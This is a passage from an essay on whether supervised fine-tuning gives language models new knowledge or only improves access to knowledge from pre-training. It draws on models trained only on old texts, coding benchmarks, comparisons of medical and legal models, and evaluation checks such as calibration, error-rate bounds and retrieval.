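Giving a model the start of an answer can help it produce the rest. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers longer than one token. Some of those corrections must be guesses, since anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might try Paris. The researchers therefore compared right first tokens with wrong ones of the same type and similar probability, on questions where the right start was not among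 the model's likely choices. Four models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance, which suggests some real recall but leaves plenty of room for guessing.

If a base model does well on forced choice or with a cue, and SFT then raises its closed-book score, much of the gain is more likely to come from better access to stored facts than from storing new ones. If the base model does no better than chance on any of these tests, it becomes more likely that SFT stored new facts, but the model could still have held them in a form that none of the tests can detect, like the employers in the single biographies.

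## Models trained only on old texts as a test

Several groups have pre-trained models only on texts from before a chosen date, which makes it easier to tell what a base model did not know. A model pre-trained on texts up to the end of 1930 should have had no data on the Korean War or the Python programming language. If, after fine-tuning, it handles either subject better than guessing would explain, it must have learned from the fine-tuning data or from modern text included in pre-training by mistake.

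Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie-1930, the largest language model trained only on old texts that they knew of. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a second model on modern web pages. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's list of models, it has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation. But the two sets of text differ in quality as well as date. Levine and colleagues found that models learn much less efficiently from machine transcriptions of old pages than from human transcriptions, even after some cleaning of the machine transcriptions.

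Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe their model TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, and its 54 billion tokens of training text come almost entirely from digitised books in Harvard's library. They compared TypewriterLM with talkie and with GPT-1900, a model of 3.29 billion parameters that another developer trained on texts from before 1900.

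A cutoff is only as reliable as the dates on the documents. Talkie has a little knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because the filter for anachronisms missed some modern text. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records that date a periodical by the year the series began. An early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training data included a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that started in 1789. A tuned model that correctly answers a question about an event after the cutoff may therefore have learned the answer in pre-training, so researchers need to compare it with its own base model.

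### Teaching an old model to chat

If SFT can pass on facts, ordinary instruction data could teach talkie about things from after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues therefore began by fine-tuning it on prompts and answers drawn from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. Next, they had talkie respond to synthetic prompts and trained it to prefer the responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. A last round of SFT used selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Modern models thus influenced the last two stages, and the effect was visible in a smaller version of talkie, which responded in lists after the second stage.

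Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM's training answers. Every word and number in an answer had to appear in the old passage it came from, except function words such as "the" and "thou". A program discarded answers that broke the rule, though it allowed small changes in word endings and corrections of scanning errors. The answers could therefore repeat facts from the old books but could hardly introduce later ones. Luo and colleagues made one dataset of 1,030 examples, modeled on LIMA, and another of 287,860, and trained a separate copy of the model on each.

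GPT-1900's developer, by contrast, used answers that modern models had written freely. When GPT-4o-mini compared the models on 376 prompts suited to the period, it preferred the TypewriterLM copy fine-tuned on the small dataset to GPT-1900 in 46.5% of cases. That score is unimpressive, since TypewriterLM is more than twice as large, but the copy had evidently learned to answer requests without modern answers to imitate.

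Makers of finance models have the same problem, because an economist can't fairly test whether a model would have forecast the 2008 crash if it was trained on text about the crash. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They used GPT-4.1 to screen the instruction data for anything that appeared or became important after 1999, and kept only the roughly 425,000 examples it passed with full confidence. After tuning, no model correctly completed a prompt about a president or major event from after its cutoff, but the test had only a dozen prompts, too few to catch an occasional leak. He and colleagues also accept that the screen can make mistakes.

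Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DatedGPT* that knowledge from after a model's cutoff is difficult to detect and filter out of ready-made answers. For each of their twelve finance models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, they had a modern model write about 60,000 questions and answers using only words from that year's documents and a list of function words. In taking this precaution, they assume that SFT can teach a model facts. GPT-1900, which was fine-tuned on freely written answers, gives some idea of what happens without this restriction.

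### What tuning did to recall

Luo and colleagues took events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. They gave each model a short description of an event and asked it to explain the event and give the year. They removed descriptions that contained a year and events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could not date and explain, which left 1,744 events. The same Gemini model graded the answers. To pass the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and some correct information that was not in the description. The relaxed standard did not require the right year. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed for events before and after each model's cutoff.

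| Model | Cutoff | Before, strict | Before, relaxed | After, strict | After, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Talkie, tuned | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
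| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Mr. Chatterbox and TimeCapsuleLLM are small models trained on 19th-century English. They recall so little from before their cutoffs that their near-zero scores on later events are uninformative. There are no scores for GPT-1900's base model to compare with the tuned model's, so we can't tell what tuning changed.

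Tuning raised talkie's strictly correct answers about the 719 earlier events from about 21 to 248, but it still had none about the 1,025 later ones. Under the relaxed standard, its correct answers about later events rose from about three to nine. That could be chance, or tuning could have made the leaked pages easier for talkie to use, as it presumably did with the older material. The Claude models that judged talkie and chatted with it must have had information about most of the later events, but talkie acquired almost none of it.

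This fits the idea that SFT only brings out what pre-training stored. But the test used a format the base model had never learned, and the model may often have continued the question instead of answering it, so its score of 2.9% is a poor estimate of its stored knowledge. Much of the twelvefold rise could come from learning the format rather than from easier access to stored facts.

Luo and colleagues also made a measurement that doesn't depend on answering. They gave each model the description of an event followed by its year, and calculated how improbable the model found that text, in bits per byte:

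$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{length of text in bytes}}$$

The base version of talkie averaged 1.14 on descriptions of events before its cutoff and 1.61 on descriptions of events after it, a ratio of 1.41. After tuning, the averages were 1.32 and 1.87, a ratio of 1.42. If tuning had taught talkie much about the earlier events, their descriptions should have become more predictable relative to the later ones, and the ratio should have grown. The ratio hardly changed in TypewriterLM or GPT-1900 either. This is evidence against tuning having stored a large amount of knowledge about events on either side of the cutoff. It doesn't rule out some storage, because learning one date has little effect on the average over a whole sentence.

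Talkie's tuning data also included old encyclopedias, which could state facts about events before 1931 but not about later ones. If SFT had stored those facts, it would have produced the same lopsided pattern as elicitation. This is less of a problem for TypewriterLM, which was tuned on only 1,030 examples. The tuning raised its relaxed score on earlier events from 6.1% to 20.5%, or about 83 more events out of 576. A thousand answers taken from two centuries of writing are unlikely to have covered many of those events. Lucky guessing doesn't explain the gain well either, since the model's guesses about later events almost never passed, though those events may be harder for a model trained on old texts to guess about.

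The dataset of 287,860 examples produced almost the same relaxed score, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. But it produced more right answers by the strict standard, about 36 compared with 21. The extra examples may have given the model more practice in stating dates, or some of them may have contained the dates in question.

The zeros for later events are weaker evidence than they look, because the modern models had little reason to mention those events. Claude Sonnet only rated talkie's responses, and Levine and colleagues used the conversations with Claude Opus to improve how talkie chats. GPT-1900's training answers may not have covered the 20th century much either, since its developer wanted a model that knew nothing about it. Comparisons between teachers have the same coverage problem. Fine-tuning talkie on questions about events after 1930 would be a fairer test,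 and the experiments with invented facts suggest it would learn many of the answers.

### A model from 1930 learns to repair software

For programming, the fine-tuning data did contain what pre-training lacked. Levine and colleagues first tested their models trained on old texts by prompting alone, with a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. These models did far worse than their counterparts trained on web text, which included code. The old-text models' only correct solutions were single lines or small changes to an example. In one, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The old-text models therefore had little programming ability for SFT to elicit.

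For *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned the base model on 100,000 trajectories from SWE-smith, a collection of software bugs for training. Each trajectory records a model's work on a bug, including the commands it ran, the output it got back and the changes it made to the code. The test was a 446-task version of SWE-bench Verified, in which each task is to repair a real open-source program. Over five runs, the tuned model solved between 16 and 23 tasks per run, an average of 4.48%.

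The same developer also fine-tuned talkie's web-trained twin. In *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm reports that the twin solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks in three runs, an average of 5.75%. According to the published details, both models were trained on the same 100,000 trajectories, with the same learning rate and number of steps. But the developer reset the twin's tokens for marking turns in a chat, which should matter little after so much training.

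The gap between the two models is 1.27 percentage points. The developer gives errors of ±0.69 for the old-text model and ±1.04 for the twin, which match the standard deviation between runs of each model. The standard error of the gap is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69^2}{5} + \frac{1.04^2}{3}} \approx 0.67$$

The gap is a little under two standard errors, and with only three runs of the twin, this is weak evidence that the models differ. It is not good evidence that they are equal either, because the data would also fit a true gap of 3 points, which would mean the twin solves about two thirds more tasks. The calculation also leaves out random variation between training runs, since the developer trained each model only once.

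More importantly, the old-text model solved about 20 tasks per run. A model can't repair a Python program by luck, and nothing published before 1931 explains how to do it. Some code may have leaked into talkie's pre-training text, but the HumanEval results suggest that it learned very little from that code. SFT must therefore have taught talkie most of what it needed to know about Python and computer commands. This contradicts the strong claim that a model's capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training.

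Pre-training on old books probably still helped by teaching talkie to read English, follow instructions in its prompt and copy patterns. Running the same SFT on a network with random weights would show how much it helped. The task also gives the model the faulty program to read, so it tests a skill more than stored facts. A model could become fairly good at finding and changing the right line of code without being able to recall much about the software.

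The small gap between the twins is only weak evidence that SFT supplied nearly everything either needed, because both scores are low and two weak models can fail the same hard tasks for different reasons. Results from modern models suggest that pre-training still makes a large difference. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 400,000 SWE-smith trajectories. On SWE-bench Verified, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 4.0% to 26.8%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter one reached 18.6%. Both are much smaller than talkie and scored several times higher. Their pre-training presumably included far more code, but they were also fine-tuned on four times as many trajectories and evaluated on a slightly different version of the test.

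### Whether a billion tokens still counts as fine-tuning

The published details give an estimate of how much text the talkie experiment used. Training ran for 2,000 steps on eight processors. If each processor handled one full sequence of 65,536 tokens per step, the total comes to

$$2{,}000 \times 8 \times 65{,}536 \approx 1.05 \text{ billion tokens}$$

Olmedo gives a second way to estimate the figure. The 400,000 trajectories in that project came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or nearly 14,000 each, so 100,000 of that length would come to about 1.4 billion. The loss counted only the tokens the model was supposed to write, so talkie learned to predict fewer than 1.4 billion. The rest, such as file contents and command output, served only as context.

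A billion tokens is about 1,400 times the size of LIMA's dataset and seven times the largest set of ChatGPT answers in the 2023 imitation study. But it is only 0.4% of talkie's pre-training text and a small fraction of what the Olmo 3 family used after pre-training. The method was ordinary SFT, and the amount would not be unusual for a large developer today.

A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could object that fine-tuning on this much text about one subject is really continued pre-training. The objection is partly persuasive, but it limits the hypothesis to small datasets. TypewriterLM learned to answer questions about its old books from a thousand examples, while talkie learned to repair a few programs from 100,000 long trajectories. Fine-tuning talkie on 1,000, 10,000 and then 100,000 trajectories would show roughly how many it needs to learn to repair programs.

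## What this means for trusting fine-tuned models in specialised fields

Fluent answers in the right vocabulary are poor evidence that a fine-tuned model knows its field. Suppose a nurse asks a medically fine-tuned model about morvadine, a drug invented for this example, and it replies "15 mg once daily, reduced to 10 mg in patients with kidney disease." The model could write this whether it had stored the drug's leaflet or had only learned how such leaflets are worded.

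*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares the general assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of it fine-tuned on medical data. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2025) lists UltraMedical among the medical models made without continued pre-training, so this comparison is closer to a test of supervised fine-tuning than most. Both models read clinical notes and chose the definition of a medical term from five options. UltraMedical got 74.1% right and the general model 76.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. But UltraMedical was clearly more overconfident, and its high-confidence answers were right less often than that confidence implied.

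Another task was to decide whether a term in a note was jargon. UltraMedical scored 53.1% and the general model 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When only UltraMedical was wrong, it had nearly always called an ordinary term jargon. But the labels are debatable, so this is weaker evidence than the overconfidence about definitions. Experts had originally marked all the terms as hard for lay readers, and Keng and Sun relabelled as ordinary the ones whose meaning closely matched an everyday dictionary sense.

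Keng and Sun also split each answer into the contributions of the model's components. The four components that did best on definitions were the same in both models, and changing only how much each component counted closed the gap between the models. Medical tuning seems to have changed how strongly this model relied on knowledge it already had, but the comparison covered only one pair of small models, so it can't show how common this is.

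### Medical models and the models they came from

Developers often build a medical model on a general assistant instead of a base model. Finding out what the medical training did requires comparing the medical model with the model it was built on.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. Their overall measure is a win rate, an average of how often a model does better than the others. The table shows the win rates of three medical models on the benchmarks with checkable answers.

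| Medical model | Starting model | Starting model's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Medical training clearly helped both of Google's MedGemma models. Baichuan-M3, which Vitabile and colleagues chose as a teacher, was no better than its starting model on these benchmarks, but it scored higher on open-ended tasks graded by other models (0.568 against 0.516). For another pair, AntAngelMed and Ling Flash 2.0, the paper gives two sets of figures, one with a clear gain and one with almost none.

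The best general models of the time still outperformed every medical model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a win rate of 0.663 on the checkable benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 had 0.639 on the open-ended ones. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern among small models. Medical training improved MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B by about 17% and 20% over their starting models, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average.

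The gap was far wider on *LiveMedBench* (2026), which is designed to exclude cases that could have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%. Qwen3-14B, a general model about half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4%. So a developer can truthfully report that tuning improved a model even when a hospital would do better with a general one. The hospital may still choose the small tuned model, for instance if it can't send patient records to an outside company.

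Products for doctors have caused more argument. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared general models with two of them, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports figures from the version published in *Nature Medicine*. Gemini answered 97.4% of the medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

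A reviewer of the first version accepted that general models may well score highly on standard tests but found "fundamental flaws" in the design (*Peer Review File*, 2026). In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), expert raters preferred OpenEvidence. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes a lack of independent evidence on whether either sort of tool improves patients' outcomes. None of this evidence isolates the effect of fine-tuning, because a product's answers also depend on its underlying model and the documents it can search.

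### Law and science

Tuning has also helped small legal models. *LegalOne* (2026) describes three models built from Qwen3 base models. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, clearly outperformed the general Qwen3 model of the same size and came close to one nearly five times larger. The 8-billion-parameter version was competitive with much larger general models, though the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2-thinking did best. The developers left existing legal models out of the comparison because they lagged so far behind general ones.

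*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested older legal models, which performed poorly. It attributes this to starting models that were weak at general reasoning and following instructions, which legal training didn't make up for. The paper's best model, a small one trained in two stages, scored 0.689 on a measure of legal knowledge, compared with 0.644 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the highest-scoring general model. This is one of the few recent cases of a small specialised model beating a leading general one on a task that depends on knowledge of the field.

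Some legal tasks need hardly any new legal knowledge. *LAMUS* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify parts of arguments in US case law. The model reached 85.3% accuracy, about 23 points more than always choosing the most common label. General models had done worse at this task when fixed examples were added to the prompt. The fine-tuned model mostly had to learn to tell the labels apart, which SFT teaches well, so a law firm shouldn't take the 85% as a sign that the model knows the cases.

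Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured what a model gains in its new field and what it loses elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on demonstrations of how to answer either chemistry questions or US bar exam questions, making two passes through the data. Chemistry accuracy rose by 34.6 points and bar exam accuracy by 23.3. The tuning was useful, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning chemistry or law, because the test questions had the same multiple-choice form as the training questions. The same doubt applies to CTGT's finance results, because that test required calculation and careful reading.

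### What a general model loses

When Joshi and colleagues chose training settings for both chemistry and general ability, the chemistry training lowered the model's average score on nine categories of general ability by only 1.4 points. When they chose the settings for chemistry alone, the chemistry gain rose to 36.8 points and the general loss to 8.5. A developer who reports only the chemistry score would pick the second model and miss the larger loss in general ability.

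The learning rate mattered most. Lower rates often gave nearly the same gain with much less loss of general ability. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reported a similar result, and also found that none of five other remedies removed the trade-off completely. The bar exam was harder to learn without this loss. The full gain of 23.3 points came with a loss of 9.9 points in general ability. When Joshi and colleagues limited the loss to 3 points, ordinary SFT gained only 7.3 points, whereas a form of self-distillation gained 18.5.

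A smaller learning rate doesn't always preserve more of a model's abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning for one pass at two learning rates. Its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower one, and a second pass at the lower rate barely helped. The model had not yet been instruction-tuned, and the gentler training may have left it partway between two ways of answering. Whatever the reason, a buyer can't infer from the training settings that a model has kept its abilities.

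An exam score would not reveal the damage either. Most of the decline Joshi and colleagues found was in tasks where the model writes its answer, such as coding, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Scores on MMLU and other multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. A medical model could therefore keep its exam score while getting worse at writing a discharge summary in the format a hospital requires, or at refusing a dangerous request. Neither the loss on the training task nor the distance the weights had moved was a useful warning sign. But testing only general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful requests led Joshi and colleagues to the same settings as testing all nine categories, so a check for damage need not cover all nine.

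### What earlier medical comparisons got wrong

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) raised the best-known doubts about medical models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared seven medical language models with their starting models on exam questions and questions about research abstracts. For each model separately, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the one that did best on practice questions. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a difference only if it was unlikely to be due to chance.

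Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with general ones. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. Medical training looked more useful than it was when they used one fixed prompt for every model and skipped the statistical tests. They suggest that the general models may already have had strong medical knowledge, perhaps because their pre-training included some of the articles used in the medical training.

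These figures are weak evidence about the effect of SFT alone, because most of the seven models had been through continued pre-training on medical articles or guidelines, and the makers of two had not disclosed their data. The figures also come from older models, all built on the Llama 2, Llama 3 or first Mistral generations, and the later MedGemma results are more favourable to medical training.

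*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, added questions about real clinical notes. On these, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test, the medical models led by an average of only 1.6 points on medical knowledge questions and had no overall advantage on clinical notes. The notes are the more relevant test for a hospital, because its staff work with abbreviations and incomplete sentences more than with exam questions.

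Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *M-QALM*, fine-tuned small models on medical questions and tested them on datasets held out of training. Training on multiple-choice questions improved a Llama 2 model's scores on unseen multiple-choice sets, which they took as a sign that it had acquired medical knowledge. Training on questions with free-form answers didn't improve those scores, but it raised one measure of written answers for some models, probably by teaching them the expected style.

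The difference is weak evidence that multiple choice is a better way to store knowledge, because the multiple-choice training data contained about 197,000 questions and the free-form data only about 47,000. Practice in answering multiple-choice questions can also account for much of the improvement. Before training, the model MPT scored 27.6%, no better than guessing, and Flan-T5, which had already been instruction-tuned, scored 51.8%. After training on the same questions, they scored 53.2% and 52.9%. MPT's gain was more than twenty times Flan-T5's, but it is very unlikely to have learned that much more medicine.

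Subramanian and colleagues went through cases where tuning had corrected an answer and estimated that similar questions in the training data explained about 60% of the improvement. The other 40% could come from new knowledge, better recall of old knowledge or practice with the format.

### Checks for a buyer or regulator

The easiest useful check is to give the starting model the same questions as the fine-tuned model, with a good prompt. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who make medical models, call starting models the "main competitor" of medical fine-tunes. If the starting model does as well with a page of instructions and a few examples, tuning has added convenience and little knowledge. The buyer should also try a current general model, because the starting model may be two generations old. Each of these two models needs its own prompt, chosen using questions that are not in the final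 test.

A test of a fine-tuned model should include facts that the tuning data didn't contain. Otherwise a high score may only show that the model was trained on the answers, and most questions at work will be about something else. A public exam should not be the only test. Jeong and colleagues had to leave three medical models out of their knowledge comparison because the developers had trained them on the same question sets. A hospital pharmacist could instead write a few hundred questions from the hospital's own guidelines and ask the developer to search the tuning data for near matches. Scoring matched and unmatched questions separately would show how well the model answers questions unlike those it was tuned on.

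Tests should reword their questions because a model that learned a fact in one form may not be able to use it in another. A tester can ask for a drug's dose directly, include the drug in a patient's case, or present a prescription with the wrong dose to see whether the model points out the error. Multiple-choice tests should also change the order of the options. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the options on one small benchmark, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points between runs, compared with 2 when the order stayed the same. Adding one more wrong option to another test lowered many models' scores. Medically tuned models were also more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so the grader had to accept correct answers in unexpected formats, since the test could otherwise have underrated those models.

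A single accuracy figure doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, and wrong answers can do more harm. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions, getting 75 right and 25 wrong, while another gets 70 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 20. The first is more accurate, but most hospitals would prefer the second for drug doses. Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model behave more like the first, so testers should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. They should also include some questions about invented drugs, where the only right response is to admit ignorance.

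If the model can report its confidence, the tester can check that as well. Keng and Sun used a standard measure called expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, acc(*b*) is the share of the group's answers that were right, and conf(*b*) is the model's average confidence in them. If half the answers have a confidence of 90% and only 70% of those are right, that group adds 0.10. The formula treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so checking the most confident group separately is useful.

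Dangerous errors may be too rare for a short test to catch. If a model makes none on *n* independent questions, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at the 95% level comes from solving

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test in which a model answers 300 dose questions with no dangerous errors rules out an error rate above about 1%. A hospital that asks 1,000 such questions a week might still receive up to ten dangerous answers each week. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions, again with no dangerous errors.

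Buyers should also ask who wrote the tuning answers and which documents the writer had. A teacher model is much less likely to pass on its own mistakes if it has the current guideline in its prompt than if it answers from memory. Developers can disclose this information. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues list about two million examples for their Aloe models, name GPT-4 and ChatGPT as the writers of some of them, and break down the medical examples by task. Nearly a third are multiple-choice questions with written reasoning, so good exam results from these models would be partly due to practice.

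The teacher can then take the same test with and without its documents. Comparing results question by question is more informative than comparing average scores.

| Starting model, well prompted | Teacher | Tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The starting model already had the fact |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Tuning supplied the fact or made it easier to recall |
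| Wrong | Wrong | Same wrong answer as the teacher | The student may have copied the teacher's mistake |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Tuning damaged the fact or the model's access to it |

For the second row, the tester would want to know whether the tuning data contained the fact. If it didn't, easier recall is the better explanation. The last row matters most to anyone replacing a general model with a tuned one, because the general model could answer those questions.

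### Tuning or looking it up

A developer who wants a model to use particular facts can put them into the weights, by SFT or continued pre-training, or use document retrieval. In retrieval, a search program finds passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged.

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

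| Model | Question only | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3 | 51.4 |

Medical training helped, and neither effect of the passages was statistically significant. Buskila concludes that a team building a small medical system should look for a medically trained model first. That seems right for exam questions, but the study offers little evidence about looking up a dose. The exam questions mostly require reasoning about a patient. The passages were explanations of other exam questions, chosen from a collection that may not have contained the answer. Buskila also notes that such small models may struggle to use three extra passages. MedGemma's advantage can't be credited to SFT alone, because Buskila attributes it to fine-tuning or continued pre-training on medical text.

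Medical training matters much less when the prompt contains the right documents. *MedMeta* (2026) tested MedGemma and Gemma on writing the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. When the models had to rely on memory, other models graded MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's. When they received source material, neither human experts nor the grading models found a significant difference. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested models on questions about appraising a scientific article, with the full text supplied. It compared medical and general models in pairs, and only one pair differed significantly.

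Continued pre-training makes sense when a model lacks a whole body of language, such as German clinical vocabulary, because a search program can't supply a general command of it. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes training models on German medical text and then merging their weights with those of other models to restore their ability to follow instructions. The 7-billion-parameter models did much better on German tests, and one of them won about 3.5 times as many comparisons with a 24-billion-parameter general model as before. But the models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages, and the disappointing results from 2024 show that continued pre-training doesn't guarantee an improvement.

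There is less evidence for SFT on a company's own facts than common practice suggests. In *Beyond QA Pairs*, Ratnakar, Talasila and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on material from a data-centre company, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Correct product recommendations rose from 30 to 70 in 100. The prompts listed the available products, so the model had to learn how to choose among them but didn't need to memorise them. Ratnakar and colleagues conclude that the method is poorly suited to storing facts, because a model trained on concepts, such as what a patch panel is, scored higher than one trained on specific facts, such as how many sites the company has in California. That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because each model was tested on its own kind of question and the factual test may simply have been harder.

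Facts that change are easier to update with document retrieval than with fine-tuning, however the two compare on benchmarks. When a regulator lowers the maximum dose of morvadine, a hospital can replace the leaflet in minutes. Fine-tuning on the new dose takes longer and may leave the old one in the weights, where a differently worded question could still bring it out. Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment on recent news suggested that putting new facts in the prompt can also make them easier for a model to reason with.

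It is harder to decide whether to use SFT for rare facts. A strong model may have stored an uncommon side effect and need only help recalling it, while a smaller model may never have stored it. Teaching a model thousands of such facts by SFT takes many repetitions and risks making it forget older knowledge, whereas a searchable reference work can hold them all. SFT looks more reasonable for a short, stable list that the model will use constantly, such as a telecoms company's fault codes, provided someone tests every entry in several wordings.

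Safety-critical facts should come from a document, and the system should show the user the passage. A pharmacist can check the passage against the leaflet, and a regulator can inspect the collection of documents, but nobody can check a dose by inspecting a model's weights. Retrieval can still fail. When Ratnakar and colleagues searched the whole collection to improve their training answers, the answers got worse because the search often returned the wrong documents.

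If the search finds the right leaflet for 95% of questions and the model reads it correctly 98% of the time, the system will give the documented dose for about 93% of questions. Most of the errors will come from the 5% where the search failed. In those cases, a model trained to answer every question will probably supply a dose from memory, in the same confident style as its other answers. A developer can use SFT to prevent this by including examples where the prompt contains the wrong leaflet or none, and the answer says that the dose wasn't found. These examples teach only a way of responding, so SFT should work here whether or not it can also teach domain knowledge.
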